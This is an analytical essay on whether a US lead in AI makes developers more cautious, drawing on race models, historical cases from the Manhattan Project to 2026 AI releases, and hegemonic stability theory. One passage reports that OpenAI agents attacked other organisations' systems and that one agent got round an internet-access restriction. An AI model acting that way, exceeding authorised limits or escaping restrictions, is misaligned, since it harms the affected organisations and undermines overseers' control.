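If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the follower has to accept 0.2 less safety than the leader to catch up. If enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The leader can be more cautious than its lead alone would allow, because the follower also fears a disaster and keeps its own safety at about 0.3.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
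| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The second row shows the proponents' case, in which the lead grows, nothing else changes, and the leader becomes more careful. In the third row, the measures that lengthen the lead also double enmity, and the leader ends up less careful than at the start. In the last row, halving enmity makes the leader completely safe without lengthening its lead.

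Armstrong and his co-authors give both teams the same enmity, but only the follower's matters in this derivation. In the present competition, that is how much Beijing would dread an American victory. Chip controls lengthen the American lead and plausibly increase that dread. Talk of an "eternal 1991" is unlikely to reduce it, but a credible promise to share AI's benefits might. Nobody has measured either quantity, so we can't use the formula to determine whether current policy makes American developers safer, but it does show that a longer lead doesn't always make the leader more careful.

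### Whose lead, and who knows about it

The lead in the formula is the gap between the best team and the second best, which are probably both American companies now. A seven-month lead over China does little to reduce the pressure on OpenAI if Anthropic is only weeks behind, although the two companies presumably fear each other's success less than the US government fears China's.

Adding teams raises the chance of disaster. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and everyone knows everyone's ability, the chance is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 working paper with a similar finding. When there are few competitors, giving them more resources may improve safety, because they can then work on both safety and new abilities.

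Even a developer with no close competitor would have some reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into a preference for earlier rewards, the harm a disaster would do to others, and competition with rivals. A longer lead over China would relieve only the pressure from competition.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that information about the teams' abilities can increase the danger. A leader that knows its rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. With two teams and the same assumptions as before, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 per cent if no team knows anyone's ability, including its own.

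Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a more mixed result. Two states that learn each other's abilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop most of their precautions. On balance, this openness is safer than each state knowing only its own ability, except when a small advantage makes victory much more likely. Such races are usually the most dangerous in their model. Many proponents believe the AI race is one of them. If both governments act on that belief, the race will be more dangerous even if the belief is false.

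### When the laggard gambles

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. The most powerful version a state knows how to build is also the most dangerous. The winner gets a utility of 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster lowers each state's utility by 1.

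A simplified case shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10 per cent chance of winning, a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a 60 per cent chance of losing anyway. With an enmity of 0.8, waiting is worth −0.8 and deploying is worth −0.3 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.78, so it deploys. With an enmity of 0.4, waiting is worth −0.4 and deploying −0.54, so it waits. A laggard with no chance of winning would also wait, since deploying would only add the risk of disaster.

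Risk therefore doesn't fall steadily as the gap grows. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete without taking such chances. The shared risk rises if the laggard catches up when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak. A leader facing a reckless laggard may also take more risks itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

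China is six to nine months behind and has strong developers of its own, so it looks more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one. It is less clear whether China is desperate, since its published plans don't describe superintelligence as a prize it must win.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar danger in a race to superintelligence between two countries. Each country either races, with a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, or pauses to take every precaution and may still win later. Racing is worth as much as a lead of 0.15. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which ability largely decides the winner and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good.

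| Lead | What the countries do | Chance that someone loses control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 0.1 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.2 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 6% |
| 0.5 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 0.4% |

Two evenly matched countries can both pause if they trust each other, because each still has an even chance of winning safely. A country slightly behind would probably lose if both paused, so it races, and the leader then races too. Once the lead is larger than the ground the country behind can gain by racing, the leader can pause and still probably win. But at a lead of 0.2, the careful leader has a 38 per cent chance of losing, which few American officials would accept.

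On these numbers, a small lead is worse than none if equal rivals would have trusted each other, and a large lead is better than a small one. If equal rivals would have raced, which seems more likely for Washington and Beijing today, a small lead does no harm and a large enough one helps. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15 per cent risk is the preprint's interpretation of expert surveys.

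People in an experiment behaved much as these models would suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better. Those who were ahead chose unsafe development less often, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often. This result comes from exploratory analyses, and each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, so it is a useful hint about people but much weaker evidence about governments.

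### When caution means letting the rival catch up

A leader might also slow down and let its rival catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a growing risk of a disaster that ends their profits. In the cautious equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

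Whether caution is stable depends on how dangerous racing is. Let λ summarise the rate of disaster the companies would face if they raced, and let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's profits rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent caution is not stable.
- If λ is between that figure and (1 − g)α, caution and racing are both stable.
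- If λ is above (1 − g)α, caution is stable and a permanent race is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. When λ is 0.9, a slightly stronger company will slow down if it expects its rival to slow down after drawing level. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races too, because slowing down would reduce its expected profit by about 1.5 per cent. Faster safety research lowers both limits and makes caution easier to sustain. But if safety starts too far behind, the leader never pauses, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

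Secrecy makes caution harder to sustain. A company that can hide a new model for months can build a bigger advantage before its rival notices and responds. This is awkward for American developers, which often keep their best models private for that long.

The result is also a problem for anyone who wants American developers to slow down while keeping China well behind, because the cautious leader in this model gives up its lead. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. But the companies in their model lose only profits when a rival catches up, while a government that fears living under its rival's rules would have much more to lose from the same caution.

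The leader could instead share some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) examine such a pact in *The IAEA Solution* and find that, when the rewards for being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between them.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark's October 2024 reply to Amodei's entente strategy, *The Hopium Wars*, raises a problem beyond racers cutting corners. It distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a *suicide race*, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. Tegmark thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

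Tegmark gives no payoffs, but illustrative numbers show the difference. Each pair below lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

An arms race:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A suicide race:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
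| **The United States races** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the arms race, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In the suicide race, neither country can gain by racing.

Most people in this debate think the true payoffs lie somewhere between those in the two tables. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control, and suppose it is the same whoever races. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too and 4 × (1 − q) by racing, so it should race only if q is below 25 per cent. If China races, the United States gets 1 − q by holding back and 2 × (1 − q) by racing, so it should race unless loss of control is certain. At a q of 40 per cent, each country should hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. Tegmark's argument therefore works only if q is close to 100 per cent or the two governments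 have some way to reassure each other that they will hold back.

Tegmark hopes the countries will reassure each other without a treaty at first. He wants each country, in its own interest, to allow AI that people can control and to ban AGI until its developers can show that it is safe, as drug companies must for new medicines. Commenters on his essay objected that a controllable system could still help someone build an uncontrollable one. He replied that reasonable standards would also ban fully unrestricted assistants.

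The numbers in the tables are also based on the assumption that defeat by a rival is bad but better than a disaster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that its model of a race treats the two as equally bad, though states would probably rather lose to other humans than to machines. Treating defeat as less bad than disaster can make racing more tempting when the risk of disaster is low, because a country that starts a race and loses it suffers less.

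### Whether a lead buys enough time

Aschenbrenner doubts that a safety treaty would hold. But his plan in *Situational Awareness* to use part of a lead for safety work is an answer to Tegmark, because it assumes that such work can lower q.

This is a good reply if time reduces the risk quickly enough. Suppose each year of safety work halves q, starting from 40 per cent. Using a seven-month lead for safety work would reduce q to about 27 per cent, and using two years would reduce it to 10. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* likewise assumes that the chance of building a safe AGI rises with research time, but more slowly as the work goes on.

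Tegmark doubts that a year or two would be enough. He notes that talented researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, spent many years trying to guarantee that an AI would keep its goals as it improved itself, and did not succeed. A commenter replied that one group's failure is weak evidence about other approaches, and that only one approach has to work. That is fair, but a government planning to spend its whole lead on safety would want better evidence that some approach will work in time.

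Partial success could also backfire. With the payoffs above, each country would do better by racing once q falls below 25 per cent, even if the other held back. Stafford and his co-authors found the same effect in their model, where making a powerful technology somewhat safer can lead states to use it when they would otherwise have waited.

### Loss of control or lasting dictatorship

Much of the disagreement between Tegmark and the supporters of a lead is about which disaster is more likely. One commenter on his essay suspected that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent and the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 per cent. The second range is a guess, but someone who believed both estimates would naturally want to win the race.

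Another commenter pointed out that the two risks are connected, because a dictator can use AI to rule forever only if the AI obeys. The chance of lasting AI dictatorship is the chance that humans keep control times the chance of dictatorship if they do. Two people could agree that dictatorship is likely if control is easy and still disagree about racing, because only one of them thinks control is easy. Tegmark relies on this connection when he says building AGI without a convincing plan for control would be crazy even for someone who fears dictatorship far more than extinction, and just as crazy for China.

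His argument is persuasive when there is almost no hope of keeping control, but less so when the risk is moderate. Suppose that racing guarantees an American victory, and that a free world is worth 1, a dictatorship 0.2 and a loss of control 0. If the United States holds back, a dictatorship might win, and would then be as likely to lose control as the United States would have been. If the chance of a dictatorship winning is 50 per cent, racing is better when the risk of losing control is below about 44 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, racing is better only when the risk is below about 8 per cent. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could reason this way and accept a double-digit risk, and that several powers doing so would amount to "global Russian roulette".

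Roussel and colleagues cite survey data in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe on this scale. AI researchers have no special knowledge of how likely a dictatorship is to win, or how long one equipped with AI would last. Yet with the payoffs above, two officials who agreed that the risk of losing control was 10 per cent would give opposite advice if one put a dictatorship's chance of winning at 50 per cent and the other at 10 per cent.

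## Whether leaders in technology races have used their margin for caution

In the race models, a competitor that is far enough ahead can usually afford to be careful. Several countries and companies have known, or believed, that they were ahead in a technology race. What they did next is some evidence about whether the United States would spend a lead in AI on safety. A case supports the argument for a lead if it meets three conditions:

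1. The leader knew it was ahead.
2. It took a precaution that cost it time, money or an advantage it wanted.
3. It would not have taken the precaution without the lead.

The third condition matters because leaders can be cautious for reasons unrelated to their lead. A space agency that grounds its rockets after a fatal accident might well have done the same if it had been in second place. Nobody can rerun these races without the lead, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as what decision-makers said at the time and whether their caution ended when they lost the lead.

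### The atomic bomb

Fear of a German bomb drove the American project at first. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on that conclusion, since failing to find a German bomb project didn't prove there wasn't one. But by June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense.

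In November 1944, an Allied mission called Alsos captured German documents in Strasbourg that gave firm evidence about Germany's atomic program. The mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. He noted that the capture came eight months before the first American test, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

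The project did not slow down. According to CERN Courier, staff at the Los Alamos laboratory worked urgently, and few questioned whether they should continue. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat did question it, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, calls him the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to leave for moral reasons.

Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, recalled asking why the others had stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's recollection, written 40 years later, and he had taken a side.

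The lead over Germany made so little difference partly because the bomb had acquired other purposes. American planners discussed Germany as a first target and apparently rejected it as early as May 1943, according to IEER, an American research institute. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

The country was still at war, and any delay might have led to many deaths, but Groves and Stimson could have taken precautions without stopping work on the bomb. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists proposed demonstrating it in an uninhabited place before using it on a city, and the government's scientific advisers rejected the idea. The Manhattan Project therefore meets the first condition but not the second. During the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, the United States proposed international control of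 atomic energy but kept building and testing bombs while the talks continued.

### American missiles after 1961

In 1957, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 intercontinental missiles by 1961, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The actual number was four. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on this supposed missile gap, and as president he joked on tape that he was one of those who had spread the myth.

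The intelligence agencies corrected most of the error in September 1961. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), their estimate published by the State Department, credited the Soviet Union with 10 to 25 intercontinental launchers and called this a "sharp downward revision." Air Force intelligence dissented and said about 50. By then the United States had 42 land-based intercontinental missiles and 80 missiles on submarines.

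That month Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, drafted a plan for the next six years. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles at sea by 1967. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minutemen and the Navy 720 Polaris missiles. McNamara calculated that the extra forces the services wanted would cost about $10 billion over five years and destroy few additional targets. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because he thought Moscow would probably find its position "intolerable" and start an arms race.

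Several of Kennedy's advisers thought even McNamara's plan was too big. Taylor reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that the proposed forces seemed to most of them to "exceed requirements that can be justified on purely military grounds". The new intelligence strengthened their case. They asked whether 29 missile submarines, threatening about 150 Soviet cities, would deter Moscow as well as the planned 41, threatening 200. But they saw that many Americans believed security required ever more missiles, and that the administration would have to change their minds.

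The United States did not cut its planned missile force. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, counted 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris launchers, the same numbers he had recommended six years earlier, before anyone had time to absorb the new estimate. He explained that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case".

Domestic politics had helped keep missile numbers up. According to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen seemed to think in 1963 that 950 Minuteman missiles could do almost the same job as 1,200, but he did not press for the cut. An official who commented on the Pentagon's plans that year, in a document published by the State Department, did not pursue the matter for similar reasons. The saving was small, and he did not want to offer a target to "Goldwaterism", the hawkish politics of Senator Barry Goldwater, who became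 the Republican presidential candidate in 1964.

Kennedy and McNamara showed some restraint by refusing the Air Force more than half of the Minutemen it wanted. They would have found that much harder if the missile gap had been real, so the third condition is partly met. But they thought the extra missiles were nearly useless, and this caution saved money while giving up hardly any military advantage.

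### Apollo, germ weapons and DNA

By the end of 1966, NASA had reason to think it was ahead of the Soviet Union. It had flown ten Gemini crews in two years, while the Soviets had flown one crew. But NASA did not know how close the Soviets were to a Moon flight, and it had promised a landing by the end of the decade.

On 27 January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which almost anything burns fiercely, and the hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not get out in time. The flight director Gene Kranz recalled telling his staff afterwards that they had been "too gung ho about the schedule". NASA then went more than 20 months without a crewed flight while engineers redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and changed the mix of gases used in the cabin on the launch pad.

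This precaution was costly, but NASA took it in response to the fire. The Soviet Union, which was behind, also stopped its crewed flights for 18 months after a cosmonaut died in April 1967. NASA accepted more risk once the race looked close again. In December 1968, it sent three men around the Moon on only the second crewed flight of the redesigned spacecraft, partly because of reports that the Soviets might soon send people there too.

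President Richard Nixon's decision on biological weapons looks more like the behaviour the argument predicts. On 25 November 1969 he renounced them and ordered the military to destroy its stockpile, saying that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, and no accident had forced his decision.

The American nuclear arsenal explains Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons better than a lead in those weapons does, because American intelligence knew little about the Soviet programme. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. His advisers also doubted that germ weapons would be much use in battle, and they did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore lost little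 by giving them up, and doing so helped to protect its advantage in far more expensive weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They acknowledged acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and said that worthwhile research would be delayed. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the danger.

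The DNA pause is the best of these examples of people slowing down before anything went wrong, but it was not a case of a leader using its lead to be cautious. The leading laboratories asked everyone to stop at once, so those that complied did not have to fear falling behind others that did. The field was small, and most of its members depended on public grants, so they had good reason to comply. Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown is more like Asilomar than like a leader pausing alone, though AI developers have much more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did.

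### AI companies before and after ChatGPT

Anthropic had a working version of its Claude model in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. The company explained in March 2023 that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

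This case comes closer to passing the test than any of the older ones. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first widely used AI chatbot, which was certainly a sacrifice, since ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Anthropic's lead also mattered to the decision. Holding back a model slows a race only if the model is better than those competitors offer, and Anthropic released Claude once its advantage had shrunk.

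There are reasons for doubt, though. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so Anthropic was ahead only of publicly available models. Anthropic was also a young company with few staff and little compute, and may have had practical reasons to wait. It gave its public explanation afterward, and it benefits from that explanation.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after training it. During that time, more than 50 outside experts tested it for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the release might speed up a race among developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, but OpenAI didn't wait. It had already released ChatGPT, with a weaker model, in November 2022. OpenAI also used the seven months to make GPT-4 a better product, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was a precaution.

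A comparison with later models suggests that OpenAI's lead did help it test GPT-4 for longer. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers who once had months to examine OpenAI's models for dangers now sometimes had only days, and that competitive pressure was one reason. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both explanations may be true, but if competition accounts for even part of the change, GPT-4's testing period was long partly because OpenAI had no close competitor.

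Google announced a capable conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it from most of the public for well over a year because it worried about what the model might say and how that would affect its reputation. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers declared a "code red", which *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) lists alongside Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to shorten its internal reviews and reconsider how much risk it would accept. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public that March.

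Google's reversal is good evidence that its caution depended on feeling safe from competitors. Google also had commercial reasons not to rush out a chatbot, since it earns most of its money from search advertising. But those reasons still applied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Google largely abandoned its caution. Because OpenAI is also an American company, a longer lead over China would have made no difference.

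### Restricted releases and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This makes the third condition of the test company policy. Supporters of a lead can reasonably cite it as evidence that developers think about caution as the argument says they do. But Anthropic has also announced in advance that it may keep going without adequate safeguards if it is level with its rivals, whether or not those rivals are Chinese. The new policy is only a statement of what Anthropic would do, and the company has more to gain from appearing ready to pause than from pausing.

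In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted those organisations to repair their systems before others had similar tools. Anthropic gave up sales by limiting access, though it could still charge the selected organisations and use the model itself.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it learned about the model's abilities. Its lead probably made the restriction worthwhile, because keeping a model from the public protects few people if a rival is already selling one as good. Mythos Preview is therefore a fairly strong case of a company using a lead for safety. But Anthropic delayed only the wider release and went on building more capable models.

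OpenAI interrupted its training more than once after the attack by its agents in July, which was one of several such incidents over the summer. Parrack notes that the company has since notified more than 100 organisations about the activity of misaligned agents. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, after an agent got round a restriction on internet access, the company paused training of its most capable models again. Reuters reported that it then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests.

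Parrack reckons that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. But OpenAI paused in response to incidents and shelved the model because of poor test results. It would have had strong reasons to stop even in second place, since other organisations were finding its agents in their systems. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, pointed to another motive when he told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. The lead may have made the pauses easier to accept, but nothing OpenAI did clearly depended on it.

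Parrack instead concludes from the same events that a developer that avoids accidents may lose less time than one that keeps having to stop. If so, some caution causes no net delay, and a developer doesn't need a lead to exercise it. This is plausible for better security around test environments, but less so for the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei wants, which would take longer than all of OpenAI's interruptions combined.

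### A president who claims a lead and refuses to slow down

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, Fortune (2026) reported. The order would have set up a voluntary review in which developers submitted their models to several federal agencies up to 90 days before release, according to earlier reports cited by the South China Morning Post. Trump said that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

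A voluntary review would have delayed companies very little. They could have kept training new models while the agencies tested the finished ones, and a company in a hurry could have declined to take part. Trump rejected even this precaution, saying he did so because the United States was ahead.

Trump gave a similar answer in September, the day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (News, 2026). *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. He also suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

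Trump believed the United States was ahead of China in AI. He said in January that it was leading "by a lot", and again in August, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, rated the January claim only half true because experts measured the lead in months. If anything, Trump overestimated the margin.

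It is less clear that the lead was Trump's main reason for refusing. In The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he calls the companies' concerns "a hoax" and says that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen". Somebody who believes this sees no benefit in caution and would refuse to slow down however far ahead of China the US was. In the race models, every competitor fears a disaster, and a longer lead would not make a competitor without that fear more cautious.

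Sacks argued that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission. One company can, as OpenAI did, but slowing the whole American industry is harder because developers who disagree would have to take part. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, explain that if even one major developer refuses to join, almost as much risk remains. Some people also think the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to pace development deliberately, but methods for checking that a company has slowed down are at an early stage.

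An American lead therefore gives margin to people who may disagree about whether to use any of it for caution. In September 2026, several leading developers wanted to do so, but the president did not.

### Verdicts

| Case | Knew it was ahead? | Costly precaution? | Depended on the lead? | What prompted any caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944–45 | Yes | No | No precaution to judge | Nothing |
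| American missiles, from 1961 | Yes | No, the restraint saved money | Partly | Cost and new intelligence |
| Apollo, 1967 | Probably | Yes | No | A fatal fire |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Unclear | Slightly | No, nuclear weapons mattered more | A change of policy |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Probably, but it hardly mattered | Yes | No, everyone paused together | Scientists' concern |
| First Claude, 2022 | Ahead of public models | Yes | Probably | The lead |
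| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Probably | Partly | Possibly | Concern about risks, with product work |
| Google's chatbots, to 2022 | Probably | Yes | Probably | Fear for its reputation |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Does not apply | Only a promise | Yes, as reported | The lead is a condition |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Probably | Partly | Probably | Abilities found in testing |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved model, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | No sign of it | Incidents and poor test results |
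| Trump's refusals, 2026 | Yes | No | No precaution to judge | Nothing |

None of the five older cases passes the test. The first Claude, Google's chatbots and Mythos Preview come closest. In all three, a company delayed or restricted a release but kept developing the technology.

Twelve cases are far too few to say how often leaders are careful. Even if one leader in three used its lead for caution, five cases picked at random would include no such leader about 13 per cent of the time. These cases are also the ones people still write about rather than a random sample, which favours dramatic races and visible accidents. A leader that quietly spent an extra year on testing and then had no accident would leave much less for historians to find. But companies like to describe their delays as responsible, so the recent cases may look more cautious than they were.

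The older cases also differ from AI in what people feared. Groves and McNamara mainly feared their rivals, and neither thought his own side's weapons might escape its control and turn against it. A government that expected this of its own AI might behave more like Berg's colleagues than like Groves. But officials could be far ahead of China without ever coming to expect it.

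## Whether a dominant power keeps order that others can use

Even a leader that took little care with its own AI could help other countries by keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, repairing weak software and sharing new medicines. Political scientists have argued for 50 years about whether other countries can rely on a dominant state, or *hegemon*, for services like these. *Hegemonic stability theory* is the view that international order is most stable when one dominant state supplies and enforces it.

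### Why one state might pay for everybody

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the slump was so deep because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. He said the world needed "a stabilizer, one stabilizer" (quoted in Webb and Krasner, 1989, *Hegemonic stability theory*). According to a review from the Independent Institute, the stabiliser must keep its market open to goods that others are desperate to sell, make long-term loans during slumps, and lend in a panic when nobody else will.

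Stability of this kind is a public good, which means that countries benefit from it whether or not they help pay for it. Small countries are therefore tempted to let others pay. Keohane (1982) explains in *The demand for international regimes* that large actors have more reason to provide such goods and to organise others to do so. Suppose that keeping a dangerous AI model from spreading costs 10 and is worth 30 to the world, including 12 to the United States. The United States would gain 2 even if it paid the whole cost. A country that valued the result at less than 10 would not pay for it alone.

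Other founders of the theory put more weight on power. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that a dominant state wants open trade partly because it would suffer least if trade stopped, so it can get its way by threatening to cut trade off. It can also attract other countries with its large market or use force against weak ones, as Britain did in India. Robert Gilpin, whose main book on the subject appeared in 1981, thought that the winner of a great war usually writes the rules, and that weaker states accept them partly because they have to and partly because they also grow richer.

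*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separates a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. In the coercive version, the leader could make other countries contribute by threatening to withhold something else they need.

| Who pays | Leader's net gain | Everyone else's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The leader pays the full 10 | 2 | 18 |
| The others pay the full 10 | 12 | 8 |
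| The leader pays 10 but charges the others 17 | 19 | 1 |

All three arrangements stop the model from spreading and leave everyone better off than if it had spread. So even if a leader keeps order, other countries may gain very little. Amodei's entente strategy has elements of both versions, since he would share AI's benefits with members and make staying outside less attractive.

### The record on trade

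Krasner tested his theory on six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, and by his own account it explains only three. Trade opened as Britain rose, closed somewhat as Britain began to decline after 1880, and opened again under American leadership after 1945. The theory does not explain why Britain kept to free trade until the First World War despite its decline, why the United States, which then became the strongest economy, raised its tariffs, or why trade continued to grow after 1960 while the American share of the world economy shrank.

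Krasner explains the delay by arguing that governments tend to change course only after a disaster, because their earlier policies have created powerful groups that want them to continue. This is plausible, but Webb and Krasner concede that nobody had analysed such delays systematically. They found that the American share of rich countries' output fell from 58 to 40 per cent between 1953 and 1970 and then levelled off, while world trade grew faster than output throughout. They concluded that if the United States was no longer a hegemon, the world economy had "performed too well, and remained too open" to fit the theory.

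The United States may still have been a hegemon, but a theory with only two main examples is hard to test if its supporters can also choose when each example ended. The British example is also disputed. *Free trade, British hegemony and the international economic order* calls the idea that Britain supplied the world's public goods a recent "textbook generalization".

The most powerful country does not always lead. Krasner judges that the United States made no effort to build a stable monetary order in the 1920s, although it had more power to do so than any other country. A president who boasts of an AI lead and rejects "globalist regulation" could likewise fail to build a stable international order for AI.

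American leadership after 1945 was more generous, but the United States then had a rival in the Soviet Union. Krasner notes that Washington tolerated Japanese import restrictions and the European Common Market to keep Japan and Western Europe in its sphere of influence. Webb and Krasner add that the countries that opened their economies to each other belonged to an American-led military alliance. Washington restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, even where this hurt American exporters.

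This precedent fits a coalition of democracies competing with China better than it fits an "eternal 1991", because allies may get better terms from a leader that fears losing them to the other side. But the United States kept its markets fairly open and helped found the World Trade Organization after the Soviet Union collapsed, which suggests that a leader can offer good terms even without a rival.

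### Order kept by several states

Suppose now that the American benefit from stopping the dangerous model falls from 12 to 6, and that China's is also 6. Neither would pay 10 alone. But each would pay 5 if it expected the other to do the same, because it would gain 1 by paying, and if it held back, nobody would stop the model. Snidal used simple formal models to show that a hegemon's decline can even make the overall outcome better and its distribution fairer.

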